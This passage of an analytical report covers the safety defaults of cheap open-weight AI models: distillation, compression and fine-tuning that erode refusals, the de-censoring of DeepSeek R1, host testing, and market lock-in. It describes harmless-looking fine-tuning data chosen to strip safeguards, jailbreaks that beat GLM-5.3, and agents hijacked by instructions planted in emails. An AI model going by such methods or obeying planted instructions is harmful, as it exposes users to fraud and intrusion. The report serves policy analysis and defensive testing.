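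The effect depended on the two models starting from the same weights. Training a copy to imitate the first model's outputs then shifts its weights in the same direction, whatever the outputs are about. When the researchers used numbers from the OpenAI model to train a Qwen model, the preference didn't transfer. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the effect is also fragile, because small changes such as rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

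Kimi K3 is unlikely to have picked up hidden traits from Fable, since Moonshot and Anthropic trained their models separately. The risk is greater among models derived from the same open-weight model. If one firm's version of Qwen has a fault, and another firm trains the original Qwen on that version's answers, the new model could acquire the fault even if nobody can find any sign of it in the data.

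### Is the cheap baseline partly American?

If Moonshot did train K3 on Fable's answers, K3 probably got some of its manner from an American model, but Fable's safeguards may not have carried over. A developer that wants Fable's coding skill can delete the examples where Fable declines to write code, which don't help teach that skill. It also can't copy Anthropic's filters and monitoring, and its own post-training can weaken any caution the model did learn. In the joint British and American test, K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits, so any distillation had not passed on much caution in that area.

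Through distillation, a Chinese developer can use an American model to give its own model Chinese defaults. Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek had used Claude to write censorship-safe answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. If so, DeepSeek would have set the political limits, even though Claude wrote the answers.

Behaviour can pass in the other direction too. Fortune reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early post-training data for its Inkling model. Inkling's buyers may get some of Kimi's behaviour without knowing it, although later training could have removed it. A developer's nationality is becoming a less reliable guide to where its model's behaviour came from.

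### Outside pressure and the delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. According to Axios, the company had trained the model to find security flaws, but *GLM-5.3* reports that the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected.

Z.ai trained the model to refuse malicious tasks, added screening and monitoring to its service, and limited the most sensitive security functions to verified users. The verified-user restriction could last only while Z.ai controlled the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently keep such limits on their most capable hacking models. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with the weights after release.

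The delay may still have helped defenders. Z.ai published a record of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, eWeek reports. Each week of delay gave the projects' maintainers more time to fix them before attackers could run the model themselves. But Z.ai released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while the main model's were still pending, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Firms looking for a low price may well choose the smaller version.

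Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety in public as a reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. Concordia AI works with Z.ai on safety, so he isn't a neutral observer, but the stated reason does seem to be new. The length of the wait was fairly ordinary. Cheung and Wang report that Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and uploaded the weights 11 days later, on 27 July.

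It is also unclear who, if anyone, pushed Z.ai to wait. The Trump administration appeared to be considering rules for open-weight models, and promising caution could help Z.ai keep its American customers. Beijing could also have pressed Z.ai. China's Commerce Ministry had already met Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss limits on the most advanced models, Cheung and Wang report. But Chinese lab leaders said in July that the government wasn't pressing them to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Z.ai may simply have wanted the publicity that Anthropic got when it restricted its own hacking model.

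Waiting probably cost Z.ai little money, because customers who wanted the main model had to go to Z.ai until the weights came out. The company announced the length of the delay before it had finished testing, which suggests that it didn't expect the results to change its plans. When outsiders tested the released model, simple techniques still got past its safeguards most of the time. This case shows that an open-weight developer can wait, but it would be much stronger evidence of a new norm if Z.ai or a competitor cancelled a release after a bad test result and lost sales because of it.

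## What hosts and deployers change, and what they leave as it came

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies decide what happens to them. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, quotes the analyst Zeus Kerravala, who describes the usual path in a large company as "evaluate, fine-tune, quantize, deploy". Quantizing a model means compressing it. Kerravala says most companies do all this through Hugging Face, which Nvidia bought in September 2026. The host may then put filters around the model, and the deployer writes instructions for it. A safety default can weaken at any of these stages, or someone can replace it with a better one.

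### Compression

A host can save memory by storing a model's weights with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the smaller copy needs fewer chips and costs less to run. A firm that picks the cheapest host may therefore get a less precise copy than the one the developer tested. Škvorc suspected some hosts of serving such copies.

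Compression can undo a change made to a model after its release. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) describes a program that searches for subjects a model refuses to discuss. The researchers tried it on R1-1776-70B, which the American company Perplexity had retrained to remove Chinese censorship. The full model resisted censorship, but a compressed copy gave refusals that matched the Chinese Communist Party's line.

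The likely reason is that retraining changes many weights only slightly. If it moves a weight from 0.51 to 0.54 and compression then rounds to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.5 and the change is lost. Compression could undo a safety repair in the same way. One case about political subjects can't show how often this happens, or whether compression also weakens refusals of dangerous requests. But a firm that tests the full model and then serves a compressed one hasn't tested the version its customers use.

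### Fine-tuning on harmless data

A firm can accidentally weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that training on popular, harmless datasets made models less safe, though training on harmful examples did more damage. The safeguards of the time worked while a model was answering and did not protect against retraining by customers. Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's fine-tuning service had already made this kind of customisation common. Because that service included GPT-3.5 Turbo, the problem affects some closed models too.

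*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several explanations that researchers have since proposed. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of an answer, where the model starts either to apologise or to help. Nearly all ordinary fine-tuning examples start by helping, so training on them can shift those first words towards helping. Refusals may also depend on a small part of the weights, which unrelated training can disturb. Finally, a model learns from far more text in its first training stage than in its safety training, so further training may pull it back towards its earlier behaviour.

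The choice of harmless training data also affects a model's safety. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safety by training it on harmless examples, selected because the model processes them much like harmful ones. A firm's lawyers could read every example in such a dataset and find nothing wrong, so checking the data is no substitute for testing the finished model. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* is about estimating how much each training example degrades safety, which could help a firm leave out the worst ones.

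Careless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards most in models whose developers took the most care. DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered nearly every malicious request in CAISI's jailbreak test, so fine-tuning it carelessly could hardly worsen its result on that test. OpenAI's gpt-oss refused most of them, and a firm that fine-tuned it for customer service might remove much of that resistance without noticing. If so, choosing a careful developer's open-weight model helps less than the safety scores suggest, unless the firm tests the model again after fine-tuning.

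This research is mostly about refusals, so a firm that fine-tunes a model for an email assistant still needs a separate test for hijacking.

### Removing the censorship from DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek R1 is the best-documented case of outsiders deliberately changing a default. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected about 10,000 English prompts that R1 censored and that three other models had not flagged as unsafe. The censorship persisted when people ran the weights locally. R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97% of these cases and openly refused in only 3%, so a deployer who searched its records for refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship.

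DeepSeek also introduced censorship into models it had not built from scratch. *Discovering Forbidden Topics* found behaviour consistent with censorship training in R1-70B, which DeepSeek fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 3.3. R1-70B therefore did not keep Llama's political defaults.

Perplexity set out to reverse this. eWeek reports that its experts listed about 300 subjects that R1 might censor, collected questions about them and trained the model to answer. One question was how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. The original R1 avoided it and repeated China's claim to the island. The new version, R1 1776, analysed the risks, including Chinese retaliation against American companies.

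Perplexity's model page, *R1 1776*, describes two kinds of test. The company checked for evasive answers using more than 1,000 examples in several languages, and confirmed that the model was still good at mathematics and reasoning. The page reports no test of how the model responds to dangerous requests, so a user couldn't tell from it whether training R1 to stop refusing political questions had also made it more likely to help a criminal.

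Microsoft later retrained R1 too, and compared its version with Perplexity's R1 1776. According to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, the company used about 350,000 examples on subjects with reported biases, plus 110,000 examples of safe behaviour from Tulu 3, a public dataset. It then tested the models on 3,300 prompts, in 11 languages, about subjects that R1 had blocked. Microsoft's version answered 99.3% of them, the same as R1 1776. (The page describes this figure as "blocked", evidently a slip for "unblocked".) On 320 harmful requests, Microsoft's model produced less harmful content than either R1 1776 or the original R1. R1 1776 had also become much worse at a set of maths problems in Chinese.

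Microsoft was evaluating its own work against a competitor's, and the two companies' training differed in more than the safety examples. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that removing a model's political refusals must also remove its useful ones. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) draws a similar lesson from R1, whose censorship was neither superficial nor permanent. Outsiders could change it, but Microsoft needed hundreds of thousands of examples to do so, and a compressed copy of Perplexity's smaller model partly reverted to censorship.

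Few people seem to use the safer version now. No provider on the marketplace has offered it since 12 December 2025, according to OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1*, and Microsoft's page on Hugging Face showed 284 downloads in a month. Buyers may have lost interest in R1 because newer models had overtaken it. But a correction to R1 doesn't help a firm that runs DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Someone has to repeat the work for each new model, and by the time they finish, customers may be about to switch again.

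### A coding model built on Kimi

Cursor changed a Chinese model much more thoroughly, for commercial reasons, to make Composer 2, which came out in March 2026. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names three Chinese candidates for the starting point: GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Cursor tested how much they knew about programming, how well they kept track of a long series of edits and how well they predicted Cursor's own private code. Kimi came first only on programming knowledge and DeepSeek came first on the other two tests, but Cursor chose Kimi because its results were generally strong and it ran efficiently on the company's systems. None of these tests measured refusals, hijacking or political answers.

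Cursor then trained Kimi on a large amount of text, mostly code, and after that on realistic programming tasks, rewarding good solutions. The model's score on Cursor's own benchmark rose from 36.0 to 61.3. This training changed all the weights, so Kimi's original refusals may have survived, weakened or disappeared. The report contains no safety test that would show which happened, though Cursor may have run some privately.

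Cursor replaced some of Kimi's defaults for working without supervision. It rewarded clear communication and penalised the model for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. It also tested whether the model would leave code alone when a user had only asked a question about it. Programmers would complain quickly about such failures, but they are much less likely to notice that a coding agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page until someone exploits this.

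A safeguard can lower a model's benchmark score. According to a footnote in the report, OpenAI's safety filters refused five tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for GPT-5.3-Codex on Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, and Cursor scored these refusals as failures. That was reasonable, since a customer whose task is refused gets no work done, but a buyer who looks only at the score can't tell a refusal from a lack of skill.

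Cursor's launch announcement did not mention Kimi, so customers did not at first know whose model they were using. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger later conceded that "it was a miss to not mention the Kimi base", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, and explained that Cursor used Kimi through the host Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

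Composer 2.5 followed in May and used the same version of Kimi K2.5, according to a Cursor announcement quoted by Digital Applied (2026), although Moonshot's newer K2.6 had been on sale since April. Any safety improvements Moonshot made in training K2.6 therefore did not reach Cursor's users. A firm that has spent heavily on adapting one version has good reason to keep it, which means also keeping any flaws that the firm's own training did not fix.

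### What licences and model pages require

Developers who publish weights could tell others to retest a model after changing it, but Moonshot's terms deal mainly with credit and money. Willison explains that the licence for Kimi K2 had one unusual condition, which required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Llama's licence has a similar condition. Microsoft's *Model specific terms* require customers who use Llama to publish a notice that credits Meta.

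Kimi K3's licence goes further by requiring hosts that earn more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement. Under the full text in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, affiliates' revenue counts towards that limit, and the requirement also covers models derived from K3. The licence exempts a company's internal use and products that only embed the model in their own features, so a firm like Lindy would not need an agreement, but a large host serving it would. Customers of Moonshot's certified partners are also exempt.

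Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* argues that almost every cloud platform reselling models already earns more than that. Analysts expect few users to run K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on their own machines, according to Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants*. Unlike most open-weight developers, Moonshot therefore has a contract with the companies through which most people will use its model. It could use that contract to require filters, security updates or tests of derivatives.

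Moonshot's only known request to Microsoft, Amazon and Google is for up to 30% of K3 revenue. It had reached no agreement with them when Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants* appeared. The public licence requires users to obey the law and supplies the model "as is", but doesn't mention filters or testing after fine-tuning. Private agreements might, but customers can't see them.

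A basic test is too cheap for cost to justify skipping it. A thousand dangerous requests of 2,000 tokens each, including the answers, come to 2 million tokens, or about 26 cents at Menlo's average price for open-weight models. Another model can do most of the grading. The materials for a repair are free, since anyone can download the safety examples that Microsoft used.

Yet of the three companies above, only Microsoft published results for dangerous requests. Perplexity tested the political answers it had set out to change, and Cursor tested coding. All three had reputations to lose, so there is little reason to expect more from a student who uploads a fine-tuned Qwen. The number of Qwen derivatives doesn't show how many still behave like Qwen. To find out, someone would have to run the same tests on a large sample and give more weight to the models that people use most.

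### Who tests the models that hosts sell

Hosts could do some of this testing for their customers. The former State Department official who wrote for Just Security accuses Microsoft of retreating from such testing. Microsoft announced in 2025 that it had tested DeepSeek R1 before hosting it, but its documentation now states that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". He takes those models to include the open-weight Chinese ones.

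The quotation is accurate. It comes from Microsoft's *Safety evaluations transparency note*, which also tells customers to run their own safety tests on every model. But the disclaimer covers Anthropic's Claude as well, so it is not a judgement on Chinese models. And Microsoft does sell some Chinese models directly on Azure, its cloud platform. Microsoft writes that it has evaluated all the models it sells this way. Others reach Azure customers through Fireworks:

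| Model | Seller on Azure | Does Microsoft's evaluation cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Microsoft | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Fireworks | No |
| Kimi K2.6 | Microsoft | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | Fireworks | No |
| Claude | Anthropic | No |

DeepSeek V3.2 appears twice because Microsoft also lists it among the models that Fireworks offers, so one Azure customer can use it with Microsoft's assurance while another uses it without. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports that K3 was available through Fireworks by 30 July, three days after Moonshot published the weights. Customers can also upload models they have fine-tuned and run them through Fireworks. These models are the most likely to have lost some of their refusals, and Microsoft does not evaluate models run through Fireworks.

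When Microsoft does evaluate a model, customers may not learn the result. Its page for V3.2, *DeepSeek-V3.2*, is unusually frank, describing the model as "less aligned than other models", with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. Microsoft recommends that customers add its filters and run their own evaluations. The poor evaluation led to a warning, but Microsoft still sells the model and leaves the choice to the buyer.

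By contrast, the safety evaluations entry on Microsoft's *Kimi-K2.6* page reads, "The provider has not supplied this information." Microsoft warns there that the model may reproduce protected material, such as song lyrics, but the page has no information about jailbreaks or hijacking. *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025) introduced a Microsoft ranking that lets customers compare models on safety as well as quality and cost. A firm could use the ranking to add safety to its buying standard at almost no cost, provided it includes the model the firm wants.

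Other large hosts seem to promise less. According to Just Security, neither Amazon nor Google has publicly claimed to have tested a Chinese model. They may have tested one privately, and this finding rests on one commentator's search, which could have missed something. NVIDIA says on its Kimi K3 page that it neither owns nor developed the model, and refers users to Moonshot's documentation.

### Filters and instructions

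Hosts mainly add filters. For language models that Azure runs and bills by the token, Microsoft turns on filters for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence by default. Customers can turn them off, and the filters don't apply to connections through certain other interfaces unless the customer sets them up again. A customer who rents dedicated machines for a model has to add the filters and pay for them separately.

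These four categories are a poor fit for the weaknesses of cheap models. A convincing fake bank email contains no hate, violence, sex or self-harm, and neither does code for breaking into a company's network. Microsoft also offers a jailbreak filter, which a firm would probably need if it replaced Claude with a bare open-weight model. These filters also can't add the information that R1's stock answers about Taiwan leave out.

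Microsoft also sells a tool that attacks a customer's product with simulated jailbreaks, including instructions hidden in documents and emails, and grades the results. A firm like Lindy could run it before and after changing models to learn whether its product had become easier to hijack. The tool works best in English and does not test for political omissions, and Microsoft advises customers to have people check its grades.

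Finally, the deployer can write its own instructions. Lindy can tell its assistant to discuss only work, or to treat the contents of emails as information and never as orders. Such instructions are cheap and easy to change, but the model still has to follow them over the attacker's email, and how reliably it does so is one of the defaults that came with the download. Instructions therefore work best on models that already have safer defaults, which need them least.

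Limits outside the model are more dependable. If Lindy's software refuses to forward a password-reset message until the user presses a button, the attack fails even if the attacker has completely fooled the model. But such confirmations make the assistant less convenient, and customers buy it for convenience. The firm also has to foresee which actions are dangerous, and an agent that can run any program on a computer can take too many dangerous actions to list.

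### Why most deployers leave the defaults alone

Menlo found that only 10% of AI developers do any post-training, and 观察者网 reports that 91% of those rely on outside partners. Fewer than one developer in a hundred therefore retrains models without help. For most of the others, leaving the weights alone is sensible because they have no specialists, the model already does the job, and amateur fine-tuning could easily make its refusals worse.

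Psychologists have long found that people tend to keep the option they get by doing nothing. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 studies in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. If half of a group would otherwise choose an option, an effect of that size raises the share to about three-quarters when the option is the default. Results varied widely between studies.

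The true effect may be smaller, because journals prefer to publish experiments that worked, which inflates any average of published results. *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected for this in a larger collection of studies on nudges, meaning small changes in how someone presents a choice. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. This is a good reason to distrust the 0.68, but it doesn't show that defaults have no effect, because the collection mixed defaults with reminders, labels and other methods.

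Companies also differ from the people in these experiments because they pay staff to review their suppliers and bills, while someone who never changes a pension contribution has nobody to remind them. In Menlo's mid-2025 survey, reported by BigDATAwire, 66% of teams had moved to a newer model from the same provider in the past year, 11% had changed provider, and 23% had changed nothing. Companies were reluctant to leave a supplier, but most replaced or upgraded a model even before the rush to cheap models in 2026.

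So research on individuals probably overstates how long companies will keep a particular model, and it may also overstate how often they change its safety behaviour. People in default experiments can usually see the choice, for example as a box already ticked, but companies see no such box for whether a model obeys instructions in strangers' emails. Lindy's engineers spent weeks carefully replacing one model with another, and Cursor retrained Kimi from end to end, but neither company has published a measurement of how its product handles a planted instruction.

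Because deployers rely on partners, a few companies could change this for many others. Fireworks ran part of the system on which Cursor trained Composer 2, and it serves more than 20 open-weight models to Azure customers. If Fireworks reran a standard set of safety tests whenever a customer fine-tuned a model, the customer would see how much the training had weakened the model's safety, even if nobody there had thought to ask.

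## When a lead in adoption becomes hard to reverse

Most deployers leave a model's safety defaults alone, so the defaults stay in a product for as long as the model does. Lindy did not keep Claude for very long, because it switched once the saving was large enough. In some markets, though, an early lead has kept a product ahead for decades, and economists have argued since the 1980s about how often this happens and how much harm it does. Whether it could happen with a cheap AI model depends mainly on how much each user adds to the model's value for later users, and on how much it costs a firm to switch to another model.

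### Arthur's model of two competing products

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur explained how small accidents of timing can permanently decide which product dominates a market. He imagined two products, A and B. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses one product and keeps it. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, but all of them get more from a product that many others already use.

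The economic historian Puffert illustrates this with round numbers in *Path Dependence*. With no earlier users, a buyer gets a payoff of 10 from the product they prefer and 8 from the other. Each earlier user of a product adds 0.1 to its payoff. If product A has *a* users and product B has *b*, a buyer who prefers B gets 8 + 0.1*a* from A and 10 + 0.1*b* from B.

| Users of A | Users of B | Payoffs for a buyer who prefers A | Payoffs for a buyer who prefers B |
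|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A 10, B 8 | A 8, B 10 |
| 50 | 40 | A 15, B 12 | A 13, B 14 |
| 60 | 40 | A 16, B 12 | A 14, B 14 |
| 80 | 40 | A 18, B 12 | A 16, B 14 |

When A is 20 users ahead, a buyer who prefers B values the two products equally. Once the lead passes 20, both kinds of buyer choose A, so each sale widens the gap and B gets no more customers. If B gets more than 20 users ahead, every later buyer chooses B. The threshold is the difference in taste divided by the gain per user, or 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20.

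Until one product's lead reaches a threshold, each buyer follows their own taste, and the lead moves up or down by one at random. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical restatement, compares this to a gambler who plays until he reaches a fixed gain or a fixed loss, one of which must eventually happen. With even odds and a lead of 20 as the threshold for either product, one of them reaches it after about 400 buyers on average, and each is equally likely to win.

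### What a lower price does to the odds

If A becomes cheaper, everyone who chooses it gets one extra unit of benefit. A buyer who prefers B will now switch to A when A is about 10 ahead, because the lower price makes up for half the difference in taste, but a buyer who prefers A won't switch to B until B is about 30 ahead. A's chance of winning is the lead B needs divided by the sum of the two leads, or 30 ÷ 40, so the cheaper product wins about three times in four.

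| Starting conditions | Lead A needs | Lead B needs | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same price, tastes evenly split | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| A cheaper by 1, tastes evenly split | 10 | 30 | 75% |
| Same price, 55% of buyers prefer A | 20 | 20 | 98% |

The gain per user affects how soon the market locks in, but not which product is likely to win. If the gain doubled to 0.2, A would need a lead of 5 and B a lead of 15, and A would still win three times in four. A price advantage of more than 2 would outweigh taste, and everyone would choose A from the first sale. The last row of the table shows that luck matters much less than the phrase "historical events" suggests. Even a small majority favouring one product nearly always decides the outcome, because it keeps pushing the lead in the same direction.

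Efforts to change the result depend heavily on timing. At the start, a discount of 1 on B would make B the three-to-one favourite. Once A is 100 users ahead, even a buyer who prefers B gets 8 more from A, so the same discount would win no customers. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the model, Arthur (1983) warned that small subsidies for a product that has fallen behind do nothing, while large ones can drive out the leader instead.

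Arthur kept the model simple by assuming that buyers choose only once and can't wait, and that nobody owns the products or sets their prices. None of these assumptions holds for AI models. A firm can choose again next month, and OpenAI can cut its prices when it loses customers. Closed models have also kept most of the market even though they cost several times as much as open-weight ones, so the differences that buyers care about must be large. Larger differences put the thresholds further away.

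Additional users may also eventually stop making a product more valuable. Arthur showed that two products can then share a market indefinitely. In the example, if only the first 15 users of a product added to its value, popularity would add at most 1.5, which is less than the difference in taste. People would then choose the product that suited their taste, however large the other's lead.

### Network effects and switching costs

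The 0.1 in Arthur's example represents a network effect, which means that a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. Puffert cites Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro, economists who developed the theory in the 1980s. A telephone has a direct network effect, since it is useless if nobody else has one. A games console has an indirect one, because a console with more owners attracts more games. Expectations can strengthen either effect, because buyers who think one console will win buy it and so make it win.

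Network effects lock a market into one product only if they outweigh differences in taste and price, and only if users of the rival product can't share the benefit. For example, if two telephone companies connect their networks, the smaller company's customers can call everyone too, so the smaller company can survive.

Switching costs can lock in a customer even if nobody else uses the product. They include the money, time and inconvenience of moving to another product, and the customer stays when they exceed what the customer expects to gain before switching again. Farrell and Klemperer explain in *Co-ordination and Lock-in* that locked-in customers can't respond when a rival becomes more efficient. Their supplier can then charge them more, so suppliers compete fiercely for new customers with introductory offers and price wars.

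The low prices of Chinese models could be an introductory offer of this kind, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't easily raise the price later. If DeepSeek doubled its charges for V4 Flash, Lindy would barely be affected, because it pays Atlas Cloud, and it could switch to another host if Atlas Cloud raised its price. DeepSeek's best chance of charging more would be to keep the weights of its next model private.

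Competition between hosts protects customers from high prices, but it does little to improve safety defaults. A firm can switch hosts every month and still run the same weights, so its assistant remains just as easy to fool unless the new host adds better filters.

### The dispute over QWERTY

The best-known example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard layout. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer whose early machine jammed when neighbouring typebars struck in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce the jams, and the arms maker Remington began producing the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Other inventors had mechanisms that didn't need this layout, and some sold keyboards whose main row held ten letters that could be used to spell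 over 70% of English words.

David argues that touch typing decided the contest. It was first taught in the late 1880s, on Remington's QWERTY layout. Offices then had a reason to buy machines that trained typists could use, and new typists had a reason to learn the layout that offices owned. Changing a typewriter's keys was cheap for its maker, but retraining was expensive for typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines began offering QWERTY as well.

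To show that the market had settled on an inferior keyboard layout, David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s. They suggested that retraining typists on August Dvorak's layout, patented in 1932, would pay for itself within ten days. In 1990 the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found these experiments dubious. They pointed to other studies that put Dvorak's advantage at no more than 2% to 6%, too little to pay for retraining. According to Puffert, the design expert Donald Norman later estimated the advantage at about 10%.

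Puffert accepts that switching to Dvorak would cost more than it gained, but points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's explanation of how QWERTY won, which rests on who taught typing and on which machines. The two sides were partly arguing about different things, since David mainly wanted to show that history had decided the outcome, and his critics that the outcome was not a costly mistake. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, later questioned whether QWERTY had caused even a small loss, finding that it and its national variants had been efficient solutions to their own users' problems.

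In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis divide path dependence into three degrees. First-degree path dependence means that an early choice lasts but does no harm. Second-degree path dependence means that people later regret the choice, although they could not have known better when they made it. Third-degree path dependence means that people failed to reach a better outcome that was known and achievable. They consider only the third degree a real market failure, and they doubt that it is common.

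David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, replied that these categories were of limited use at best and could mislead policymakers. They still help identify what kind of complaint someone has about a safety default. If two models are equally safe, it doesn't matter which becomes dominant. A firm that adopted DeepSeek's R1-0528 before CAISI published its hijacking tests may have had no way to know how easily attackers could control it, in which case its choice would be second-degree. If a firm makes the same choice after reading the results, when a safer model is available at the same price, that looks more like a third-degree case.

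Liebowitz and Margolis have a good reason to expect the market to avoid such failures. Suppose product A starts with a payoff of 10 and gains 1 for every ten users, while product B starts at 4 and gains 3 for every ten users. Buyers who arrive one by one will all choose A. With 90 users, A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31. The owner of B could prevent this by selling below cost to the first buyers and raising the price once B is the better product.

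That remedy works only if customers will later pay for the benefit. A developer whose model mainly protects strangers from fraud could attract customers with a low price but would lose them as soon as the price went up.

### What could hold a firm to one model

Suppose that a firm, like Lindy, must spend $10,000 on adapting its prompts to a new model, and that the new model would cut its AI bill by 20%. If the firm spends $100,000 a month, it recovers the $10,000 in two weeks. If it spends $5,000 a month, it needs ten months, and by then a newer model will probably be on sale. Small firms may therefore keep their current model when large firms switch.

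The same $10,000 switching cost can stop a firm from moving to a safer model even when it wouldn't stop a move to a cheaper one. Suppose a safer model has the same price as the current one but would reduce the firm's losses from hijacked agents by an average of $5,000 a year. The firm would need two years to recover the switching cost, so it keeps its current model. A market can look mobile because firms keep switching to cheaper models, even though almost none switch for safety.

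Staff skills also make it harder to switch models. Engineers learn which instructions a model tends to misread and how it behaves near the end of a long task, and some of this knowledge is useless with another model. Hardware matters most to firms that run or retrain models themselves, as it did when Cursor chose Kimi.

These are all switching costs, and each firm bears its own. With a network effect, by contrast, a model becomes more valuable as more firms use it. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) describes such an effect for Chinese open-weight models, in which wide adoption leads developers to improve the models and the improvements attract more users. She warns that American companies could lose the power to set technical standards and norms, even if their models remain slightly better. Luong is an analyst at a commission that advises the US Congress on the security risks of trade with China.

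Part of this loop clearly exists. When thousands of people fine-tune Qwen, they write guides, find faults and publish software that others can use. But many of the benefits don't depend on the model family. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing group of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage the major models. If they can do the same for a new family within days, a firm loses little by switching to it from Qwen.

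Further adoption also adds less benefit as a model family grows. The first few hosts to offer a model make it much easier to use, but the fiftieth adds almost nothing. A public Qwen model for legal work doesn't help a hospital that wants to summarise patient notes. A firm that runs Qwen on its own servers sends Alibaba no data, so its daily use doesn't improve the next version unless its staff report problems or publish their work. In Arthur's terms, the gain per user is probably small, and much of it disappears early in the family's growth.

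### Common interfaces and several providers

Most hosts accept requests in the basic format OpenAI introduced, so software written for one model can often call another after changing a line or two of code. A gateway makes even that change unnecessary. The firm may still need to adjust its prompts, but it doesn't have to rebuild its product.

Customers benefit a good deal from this compatibility, but suppliers may not always want to preserve it. Farrell and Klemperer argue that firms, especially dominant ones, probably seek incompatibility too often because it can be more profitable even when it is inefficient. A developer could make its model harder to leave by adding features that exist nowhere else, such as an agent's stored memory of a company's past work. A firm with two years of such memory would lose far more by leaving than one that only sends prompts.

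Many firms already have more than one supplier. Le Monde Informatique reports that 72% of the companies using Databricks' gateway had used at least two providers by 2 November 2026, up from 36% in July. This rise overstates how quickly companies added providers, because Databricks counts every provider a company has used since 20 July, even for a single trial. Few companies had had time to try a second provider in the first week, and any provider they tried later stayed in the count.

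SaaStr's *10 Interesting Learnings from Databricks’ State of AI Agents 2026* reports that 78% of companies on the platform used at least two model families in October 2025, which suggests that using several models was already normal. The share using three or more had risen from 36% in July to 59% in October. The newer figures count providers rather than families, so the difference doesn't show a decline. Together, the two sets of figures suggest that about three-quarters of Databricks' customers have at least tried more than one supplier's models.

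Databricks' customers use a product designed to connect them to many models, so other companies probably use fewer. A firm with two suppliers may also find each hard to replace if it uses them for different tasks, such as Claude for writing code and DeepSeek for sorting invoices. Still, it has already signed contracts with both, completed the security reviews and trained some of its staff, so part of the work of moving a task from one to the other is done.

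For some work, rival models perform so similarly that a firm would lose little by switching. In Databricks' own coding tests, DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM-5.3 both passed 93.1% of tasks. If the two work equally well for a particular firm, it could switch over a small difference in price, or over a small difference in safety if it had checked for one.

### Three leaders in just over two years

The first popular open-weight model family lost its lead, which is evidence that early leads are not hard to reverse. Lambert and Brand found that 57% of new derivatives in December 2023 were based on Mistral's models. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024. Qwen's rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, when all European developers together, including Mistral, had 4%.

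Leaders have changed even faster in actual use. Among open-weight models on OpenRouter, Meta's share of tokens fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. Lambert and Brand's data cover only the ten most used open-weight models each month, so the zero means that no Llama model made the top ten, though some people were surely still using one. Even so, a fall from over a third of tokens to outside the top ten in seven months is strong evidence against lock-in on that marketplace. DeepSeek had up to 75.6% in June 2025 but only 31.1% the following January. Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and cars, released a model in December 2025 and had 27.2% of the tokens a month later.

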